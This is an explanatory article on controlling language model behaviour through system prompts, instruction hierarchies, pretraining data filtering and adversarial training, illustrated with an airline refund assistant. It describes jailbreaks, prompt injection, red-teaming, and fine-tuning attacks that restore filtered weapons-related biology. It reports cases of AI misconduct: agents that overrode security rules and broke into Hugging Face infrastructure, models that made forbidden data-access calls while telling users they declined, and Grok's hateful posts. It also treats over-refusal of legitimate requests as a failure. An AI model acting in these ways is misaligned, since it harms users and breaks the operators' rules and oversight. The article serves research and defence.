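# Training data curation and adversarial training as ways of controlling language model behaviour

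## What does it mean to control a language model's behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a question, an instruction or half a sentence, and produces words that are likely to come next. Companies now use these programs to answer customers, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Controlling a model's behaviour means making some kinds of output more common and others less common. Developers can write instructions into the text the model receives, which is called prompt-based control, or they can train the model to respond differently to the same text. Much of the training work is data curation, which means selecting, removing, labelling, rewriting or generating the text the model learns from. In adversarial training, developers also search for inputs on which the model fails, train it on those inputs, and then search again.

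No known method gives complete control. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) described success in terms of how often a model produces undesirable text, rather than whether it ever does.

One example for comparing the methods is an airline that uses a language model to answer passengers on its website and requires it never to promise a refund that the airline does not give. A similar case reached the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A passenger had booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on a website chatbot's advice that bereavement fares could be claimed up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's policy excluded claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88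 was damages. Air Canada never explained what kind of program the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning, that a company is responsible for everything on its website, would also apply to one.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The largest model described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so it computes 250,624 probabilities at each step.

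Two things determine those probabilities:

P(next token | text so far; weights)

The text so far includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents the model has retrieved and any part of the reply it has already written. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training adjusts them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is answering. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights.

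Suppose the airline's assistant is replying to a passenger with a non-refundable ticket and has written "This fare is". The model might give "non" a probability of 0.95 and "fully" a probability of 0.002 (the numbers are invented). One time in 500, the software picks "fully". "Refundable" then becomes the most likely continuation, and the assistant falsely tells the passenger that the fare is refundable. The airline could remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token. But the probabilities also depend on how the passenger words the question, and for some wordings "fully" may be the most probable token.

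A developer who wants different probabilities can change the text the model reads or the model's weights. (The sampling settings, which govern how the software picks tokens, offer less control.) Changing the text is quick and easy to undo, but the developer is not the only one writing it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traced many of the security problems of these systems to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The model receives both the airline's rule and the passenger's argument against it as tokens. Changing the weights is slower and harder to undo, and it alters the probabilities for every possible text, including texts that nobody thought of during training. Developers want this broad effect, but it also makes the side effects hard to foresee.

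### The stages, and what each can change

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion from more carefully chosen material. This stage supplies most of the model's knowledge and its general command of language, and curating the data here can change what the model has a chance to learn. The result, a base model, does not yet behave like an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes it as "knowledge without behavior". Given a passenger's complaint, a base model might well continue with a second complaint, as in a web forum thread.

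Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example requests paired with good answers. The loss function rewards the model for imitating the examples, which changes the form of its replies and its default response to a given kind of request. This stage uses much less data than pretraining. K2-Horizon's largest model was fine-tuned on about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2 percent of its pretraining total.

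Training on preferences or rewards uses the model's own attempts. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training makes highly scored replies more probable. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, the result of that check can be the reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents another open family of models, used about 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, with a mixture of checkable rewards and scores from a language model. This kind of training can change how often the model does things it already does, but, as *What Broke & Why* points out, it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

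Training can only penalise replies that the model produces during training. If no training conversation draws a false promise out of the airline's model, the rewards do nothing to discourage one, and the model may still make one in response to a phrasing that nobody tried. Adversarial training therefore searches for such phrasings.

The order of these stages varies. *Olmo 3* uses supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team first trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, then merged their weights, and finished with supervised fine-tuning to fill the remaining gaps.

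Two further controls do not change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages each time the model runs. It can give a model that thousands of businesses use the facts and rules for one deployment, such as this month's refund policy. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It can stop a bad reply from reaching the passenger, but it doesn't improve the assistant's later replies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places such filters at the stage of system integration, where developers combine a model with other software to make a product. Developers commonly combine controls from several stages so that if one fails, another may still work. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025)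 calls this strategy defence-in-depth, a term from engineering.

### Average-case and worst-case behaviour

An airline might judge its assistant on both its average-case and its worst-case behaviour. Average-case behaviour is how good the assistant's answers usually are on the questions passengers normally send. Worst-case behaviour is whether any input produces an unacceptable answer. An assistant whose usual answers are excellent can still be unusable because of its worst-case behaviour.

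Take the invented figure of one false promise in 500 replies. A test of 100 such conversations would find nothing wrong about 82 percent of the time. Over 3,000 conversations, the chance of at least one false promise is above 99 percent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the general problem this way: evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the bad output, the chance of at least one bad output in n queries is

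1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which climbs towards certainty as n grows, even when every pᵢ is tiny.

In practice the pᵢ are very unequal, and a few queries account for much of the danger. One example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which had models act as customer-service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. It measured both the average success rate and the chance of succeeding on all of k repeated tries at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time but long since overtaken, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single try and about 25 percent on all of eight tries. If every task had carried the same 61 percent chance of success, the model would have succeeded on all eight tries only about 2 percent of the time, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and failed almost every time on others.

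In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, a 2026 test of 34 models on clinical questions, more than half of the models made high-risk errors on each of the 15 worst questions. All 34 got the worst question wrong, 33 of them dangerously. An average over the whole set would barely reflect these failures.

Jones and colleagues showed that developers can use a small test to partly predict the risk across many more queries. They estimated the probability of a bad output for each test query, measured how fast the largest of those probabilities grew with the number of queries, and extrapolated. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in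 *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the related point that an automated search for failures finds where a model fails but not how likely those inputs are in ordinary use, because the search favours inputs that cause failures.

Random sampling from the full list of probabilities gives almost every sentence some chance of appearing, including a false promise. So "never" in the airline's rule has to mean "less often than some very small rate", and how small that rate must be depends on how serious a failure would be.

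Some people deliberately look for inputs that produce a model's worst behaviour. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. In the airline example, this would be a passenger's message worded to extract a refund promise. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in other material that the model reads, such as a web page or an attached document, and intended to redirect the model. (NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls this kind indirect.) In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that developers can measure or fix the failures.

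The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of individual attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published attack that sampled 392 responses to each request and counted the request as broken if the best of them succeeded. For the same model and request, a 1 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

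The opposite mistake is over-refusal, or refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. An assistant that refused to help any passenger who mentioned money would never break the airline's rule, but it would be useless to passengers with legitimate questions about fares.

### Three ways to control the airline's assistant

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, includes an airline policy that suits the example. It allows compensation only for silver or gold members, passengers with travel insurance and those flying business class. If the airline cancels a flight, an eligible passenger who complains can receive a certificate worth $100 for each person on the booking. For a delay, the certificate is worth $50 per person, and the passenger must also want to change or cancel the reservation. The assistant must confirm the facts first and must not bring up compensation itself.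 *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reuses these rules to test agents with upset customers.

Under prompt-based control, the airline would paste that policy into the system prompt and add a line such as "Never promise or imply any refund or compensation that is not listed above; if you are unsure, direct the passenger to the refunds team." This doesn't change the model's weights, and when the policy changes, someone edits the prompt.

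A labelled dataset would instead hold hundreds or thousands of worked cases, each with a judgement attached:

| Passenger's situation and request | Assistant's reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy, no insurance, change of plan; wants 10 percent back | Declines and explains the rule | Good |
| Same passenger, asking again and appealing to loyalty | Agrees to 10 percent "as an exception" | Bad: false promise |
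| Gold member with two people on a cancelled flight; asks for compensation | Confirms the facts and offers a $200 certificate | Good |
| Same gold member, same request | Declines | Bad: over-refusal |

The last two rows are needed because a dataset made only of refusals would teach the model to refuse requests in general. For supervised fine-tuning, the airline would use only the good replies. For preference training, it would pair a good and a bad reply to the same request and mark which is better.

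An adversarial training loop starts from the assistant that this training has produced. People, or another model playing a difficult passenger, try to get it to make a false promise. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes a simulated customer who accepts that the policy forbids a refund, asks for a partial one, comes down to 10 percent, suggests a voucher, and finally argues that policies should leave room for loyal customers. A human or automated judge reads each reply and flags every promise that the policy does not support. The airline adds the failed conversations to the training set with correct replies, trains the model again, and has the attackers try the new version. Formally, the attackers look for the inputs that do the most damage, while the airline trains the model to minimise that damage.

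The judge has to read what the assistant wrote. Yao and colleagues scored their agents mainly by comparing the booking database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in, which is quick and objective. But an assistant that wrongly promised a refund and never issued it would still leave the database in the correct state. Similarly, in the Moffatt case, the airline had paid out nothing, and the harm came entirely from what its chatbot wrote.

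## How far can a prompt control a model?

When an airline puts its compensation policy in the system prompt, the model is more likely to politely refuse a passenger who asks for 10 percent back, because the policy's tokens affect the probability of every token that follows. The model learned this dependence in training from many texts in which earlier passages constrain later ones, as when a text states a rule and then applies it.

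Developers can put examples in the prompt as well as instructions, a technique called few-shot prompting. An airline, for example, could write out three or four exchanges in which an assistant handles refund requests correctly, and the model would tend to continue the same way. The effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

### What a few examples can do

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested how much of an assistant's behaviour a prompt alone could supply. They gave base models, which had received no fine-tuning, a fixed prompt containing some general rules and three example answers. On 1,000 instructions that the team had assembled, the stronger base models matched or beat versions that their developers had fine-tuned as assistants.

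To explain this, Lin and colleagues generated answers with a fine-tuned model and checked how highly the base model ranked each token in them. The base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. The models disagreed mostly on words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a style and that the base model already has the knowledge. But changing a small share of tokens can change a model's behaviour a lot. For example, whether the airline's assistant opens with "Unfortunately" or "Certainly" largely determines the rest of its answer.

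The result weakened when others tested it more widely. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) gave nine base models the same prompt and compared them with their fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers a judge model marks out of 10. The fine-tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. On first questions the gap was often modest, and in two pairs the prompted base model scored higher. The gap was usually much wider on follow-up questions, where GPT-4's base version scored 5.04 with the prompt and the released GPT-4 scored 9.03. The prompt contained only single exchanges, and rewriting it with two-turn examples recovered part of the loss. Adding more good examples also helped, but the benefit levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

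Some of the original success came from the sampling settings. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, one base model scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with them. Zhao and colleagues also found that deleting the written rules from the prompt made almost no difference, so the prompt's effect came mainly from the examples. That matters for the airline, whose policy is a set of written rules. Today's assistants follow such rules much better than a base model does, because their developers trained them to.

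### Why a model must learn whose instructions come first

The airline's policy, the passenger's messages and any web page the assistant opens all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, so chat software usually adds markers to show where each part begins. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the program forces the model to rank one part above another. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn from training data to give the system prompt precedence. They noticed that DeepSeek's R1 model received the system prompt at the front of the conversation, with no marker of its own. R1 followed system prompts worse than a far smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the purpose.

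In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared a model that gives every instruction equal priority to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking the system prompt above the user and the user above text from tools such as web search, and they built training data to teach this ranking. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if no sensible answer remained.

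Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version fine-tuned without it. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63 percent on the main tests, and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of training. The model also refused more often on two tests made up of harmless requests that looked suspicious. They also tried using only a system prompt that spelled out the ranking and told the model to ignore attempts to override it, but training worked far better. A statement of priority in a prompt is only more text in the model's input, and the model has to have learned to follow it.

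OpenAI later added a level for developers, between its own system-level instructions and the user's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the resulting hierarchy formally. Start with the set B₀ of all possible replies and go down the ranking, from system to developer to user to tool. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that level i's instructions allow, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

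A passenger's request narrows the set of acceptable replies only if some reply can satisfy both the request and the airline's policy. Asking for an answer in Spanish therefore narrows the set, but demanding an unlisted 10 percent refund leaves it unchanged.

Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that were easy except that their instructions conflicted. A high-ranked message set a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program checked whether the reply obeyed it. A second model wrote the conflicting message, using feedback from the model in training. Across 16 tests, the trained model followed the higher-ranked instruction 94.1 percent of the time on average, up from 84.1 percent before training. With a safety policy in its system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe replies 0.7 percent of the time, against 6.6 percent for the original. The original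 was less safe in every category even when given the same policy. So this kind of training makes a developer's prompts more effective.

Despite these gains, the trained model did worse on ordinary chat requests, winning 66 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71 percent. Its score on a measure of user preference also fell. When the team left out the tasks that penalised needless refusals, average helpfulness on the safety tests dropped from 0.77 to 0.61. Paid testers who could revise their attempts still got the trained model to break its rules in 11.7 percent of tasks, compared with 36.2 percent for the original model.

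In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) later observed that existing training sets, including OpenAI's, pitted one restriction against another, or a restriction against a task, but never one whole task against another. They generated 9,544 artificial examples of conflicts between whole tasks. In each, the system prompt asks the model to transform the user's message in some way, and the user's message asks it to transform the system prompt. They tested the models on realistic tasks that looked nothing like the training examples, and measured performance with conflicting instructions as a share of performance without them. Training on the artificial examples alone raised that share by 34.3 percentage points for one small open model and 19.4 for another. They did not test the models against attackers who adapt to the new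 training.

Chen and colleagues open with a case from 2026 in which the ranking failed. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system prompts.

### Many rules and long conversations

Prompts also fail when nobody is attacking them. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules of the form "if this happens, output that". The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20, even though the test involved no conflicting instructions or long conversations. The models dated from early 2025, and the pass rates of those trained to reason before answering fell more slowly.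 Still, the real system prompts that the team collected averaged about five checkable rules, and an airline's refund policy could easily contain more.

A prompt can also lose influence as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models moved further from their assigned role as the conversation went on, in one case within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text and so has less effect on the model's computations.

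Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured how well 11 models kept following instructions over simulated conversations of 50 turns. Average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last when the models received a single instruction about style or format at the start. It fell by 38 percent with three instructions given together, and by 63 percent with instructions added one at a time. A reply counted as correct only if it met every instruction in force, so some of the extra loss would occur even if models followed each instruction as well as they followed a single one. The best model lost no more than 12 percent with the single instruction, but 40 percent when instructions accumulated. The instructions came from the simulated user, so the figures may not carry over exactly to system prompts, which developers train models to weigh more heavily.

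The decline may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that departures from the original instructions levelled off as conversations continued, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which they settled. Canaverde and colleagues found that when the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about where it had started, then slipped again. The airline could therefore repeat its refund rule every few turns. This is easy to do, but Guo and colleagues found that repeating the rule after the user's message, and similar additions, helped the original GPT-5-Mini more than the version they had trained. For the trained model, any small gain in rule-keeping came with a larger loss in general ability, and some of the additions made both worse.

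### Three prompts, six models

The studies so far mostly concern what a model writes. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) examined what models do when they have tools that can look up or change records. They set up six models as assistants in six workplaces, including a drug trial, a school and a law firm, with mock tools that returned invented personal data. Seven scenarios in each workplace pressed the model to fetch data it should not access.

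The system prompt came in three versions. The first was neutral. The second added three sentences telling the model to check that each action was authorised, not to touch personal data without explicit permission, and to explain itself rather than proceed if a request seemed to break privacy rules. The third instead urged the model to call its tools early and often. Combined with two wordings of each request, three levels of monitoring and three repeats, these versions produced 13,533 usable runs, plus 3,887 runs with legitimate requests as a control. A program checked each run for forbidden tool calls, and the table shows the percentage of runs in which the model attempted none.

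| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

Three sentences of safety instructions helped every model, and more than doubled the safe share for three of them. But a developer could not have predicted every effect from the wording. When the prompt urged DeepSeek's model to make more tool calls, it made fewer and so became safer, for reasons that Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain. Even under the safety prompt, in 219 runs, about 5 percent, the model attempted a forbidden call and then declined the request in its final message. In the airline example, the assistant would try to issue the certificate and then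 tell the passenger it cannot offer compensation.

Cartagena and Teixeira read the narrow range for Claude as a sign that its safety is "largely training-intrinsic", and the wide range for GPT-5.2 as a sign that its safety depends on the prompt. The experiment varied the prompts but not the training, so it cannot show this directly. Something other than the prompt must have kept Claude's safety rate at 74 percent under the least favourable wording, and training is the obvious candidate. It is less clear what that training taught. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74 percent of runs, and a run without calls counts as safe. Among runs with at least one call, Claude was safe only 24 percent of the time, and the other models between 11 and 15 percent. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about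 which calls to make.

That conclusion probably goes too far. A model that recognises an improper request and declines at once also makes no calls, so counting only the runs with calls discards its best answers. The study also reports that, under the tool-encouraging prompt, 4 percent of Claude's runs combined a written refusal with a forbidden call, and that these runs were 7.2 percent of all its refusals. Claude therefore refused in writing in roughly 55 percent of runs, nearly always without a forbidden call. Refusals without a forbidden call make up about two thirds of its safe runs, so Claude seems to have been declining the requests rather than avoiding tools in general. A better test would measure how readily Claude used its tools for legitimate requests, which Cartagena and Teixeira did not report.

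The range in percentage points also understates how much the prompt mattered for Claude, which had little room to improve. Between the worst prompt and the best, Claude's unsafe runs fell from 26 to 5 percent, a factor of about five, while GPT-5.2's fell from 84 to 27 percent, a factor of about three. Those ratios would matter to an airline that counts false promises. On this evidence, Claude's training made it much safer than GPT-5.2 even with the worst prompt, and a well-written prompt then removed most of the remaining failures.

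### Quick to change, for better and worse

The safety prompt in *Mind the GAP* needed no training data, and anyone who reads English can understand it. If it had made the model behave worse, deleting its three sentences would have restored the previous behaviour. Retraining has none of these advantages. An airline that changes its refund policy can add the new rule to the prompt for every conversation the same day, after its lawyers have checked the wording.

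Some of these advantages disappear when an algorithm writes the prompt. In *HiRoute*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left a 7-billion-weight model unchanged and trained only a short string of numerical vectors, added to its input alongside the user's words. One learned prompt raised the share of safe replies from 54 to 91.5 percent. But it required 1,200 training examples and tended to produce generic refusals, and reviewers cannot read it because it consists of numbers instead of words.

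The speed with which a prompt change takes effect is also a hazard, as xAI found twice in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users were posting examples within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

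None of that prevented a worse episode in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, and said that the language model itself was not at fault. The update had been live for 16 hours. Its instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The second instruction led Grok to join in when a thread was already hateful. xAI suspended the bot's text replies, removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt.

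## What changes when the pretraining text is filtered or added to?

When xAI withdrew the instructions behind Grok's July posts, the underlying language model stayed the same. A prompt can discourage a model from using something it learned in pretraining, but the knowledge remains in the weights, and people who get around the prompt can try to extract it. A developer who doesn't want the model to have the knowledge at all has to change the pretraining text.

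The first step is to score the text. People can't read hundreds of millions of web pages, so they or a strong language model label a small sample, and a lightweight classifier trained on those labels scores the rest. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 texts that a GPT-4 model had rated for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They also scored the texts with a second, larger model and used the higher of the two scores, because they cared more about catching harmful text than about keeping harmless text.

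A developer can then delete the high-scoring documents, rewrite them, tag them or give them less weight in training. Maini and colleagues used several of these methods. They rewrote a web page of lynching postcards, for example, as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the pictures show. They turned the worst texts into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why, and into articles making the same moral point. They also inserted a tag into harmful passages so that software could later steer the model away from continuations likely to contain it. In their safety tests of a model with 1.7 billion weights, these steps together cut the rate of harmful output from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

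Developers' own filters can be much simpler. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one developer's account of a new model, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### One unwanted document in a thousand

A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 1,000 of them unwanted, and a filter removes 98 percent of the unwanted documents and 1 percent of the others.

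| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 980 | 20 |
| Harmless documents | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Recall is 98 percent, but precision is 980 out of 10,970, or about 9 percent. The filter throws away ten harmless documents for every unwanted one. If p is the share of documents that are unwanted, r the recall and f the share of harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake, then

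precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Precision therefore falls as unwanted documents get rarer. On a test set where a third of the documents were unwanted, the same filter would have a precision of 98 percent, and its developers might greatly overestimate its precision on the web.

Low precision is often tolerable, since the filter here wrongly removes only 1 percent of the corpus. But the wrongly removed text tends to be about neighbouring subjects, so most of what a filter for dangerous virology discards will be ordinary biology.

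*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reduced this waste by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as a related subject the model should retain. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

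These methods all depend on good labels, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies obtaining them as the critical difficulty at scale. It discusses an alternative in which training steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen subset of the weights, and the developer then removes those weights. This can work even when the labels identify only half of the harmful text.

### An early comparison

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several of these options on models with 124 million weights, which were small even then. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line of code x a reward R(x), which was higher for better text.

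Ordinary pretraining maximises the sum of log P(x) over the whole corpus. Filtering drops the terms for documents whose average reward falls below a threshold. Reward-weighted regression keeps every term but multiplies it by exp(R(x)/β), so low-reward text counts for less. β sets how sharply the weight falls as the reward R(x) decreases. Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence. The model learns both kinds, and the developer prompts for good text by starting with the "good" marker.

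Conditional training gave the best overall results. It lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also reduced unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. Reward weighting helped only slightly.

Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models in the ordinary way and introduced the markers later. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 for a model trained with markers throughout, 0.0018 for one that had them for the second half of training, and 0.0023 for one that had them for the last tenth. When another language model searched for prompts that drew out personal information, it needed ten rounds to raise the score of the model with markers throughout to a level that a model with late markers reached after one. The scores were still rising after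 ten rounds, so a longer attack would have got further.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could keep such a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. It measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless material.

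A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers, and the final blocklist contained 6,178 of them. The strong filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a second classifier, which restored about half of them. Even the filter that used the most computation increased the total computation by less than 1 percent.

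In a test set where roughly a third of the documents were unwanted, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents, and 44 percent of the documents it flagged were unwanted. If only one in a thousand web documents were unwanted, that second figure would fall to about 0.2 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They dropped the 32 percent of WMDP-Bio questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and checked to which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25 percent on both biology tests.

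| Model | Hazard-related biology, options shown | Hazard-related biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they kept around half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible answers. General ability hardly changed. But the unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. Other open models of similar size scored between 52 and 65 percent with the options shown. The experiment doesn't show how much knowledge filtering would remove from a stronger model.

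The team also tried adding documents full of false biology to the final stage. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazard questions.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered subject to test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas attackers had usually needed only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

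That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) obtained a much less reassuring figure in *DETER*. After they filtered medical documents from the training text of a model with about a billion weights, the model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The two studies differ in subject and model size, but the choice of test probably matters more. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. So a filtered model can probably regain general familiarity with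 a field more easily than it can regain particular facts.

Glarou and Jaggi strengthened the filter by also training against some of the documents it removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents, making them less probable. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its predictions of general text were barely worse. But that is less than 1 percent of the number of tokens O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack.

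Filtering does not protect against someone supplying the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the abstract along with the question, because filtering had not affected their ability to read. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made them worse at answering questions about a supplied abstract. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

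A filtered model with a search tool can use whatever the search finds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool wouldn't gain much from the model. They add that a company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this by training a filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts.

### Why filtering suits facts better than habits

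Maini and colleagues had also trained a model on data with harmful and toxic text filtered out, and O'Brien and colleagues attacked it. The model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered one, and one kind of prompt attack worked better on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so deleting those documents removes the knowledge. Rudeness, or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, needs no special knowledge. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

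Filtering can also make later training harder. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model pretrained on data with medical tokens removed learned the difference, and refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford think this model only had to recognise words it had never trained on. Recognising unfamiliar words would not help with toxic language, which consists mostly of familiar ones.

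The airline's assistant has a habit of promising refunds it can't give. No filter on the pretraining data would stop this, since any model able to write a true sentence about refunds can also write a false one. Deleting every text that mentions refunds would make the model worse at ordinary customer service, and the policy in the system prompt would still bring up the subject.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

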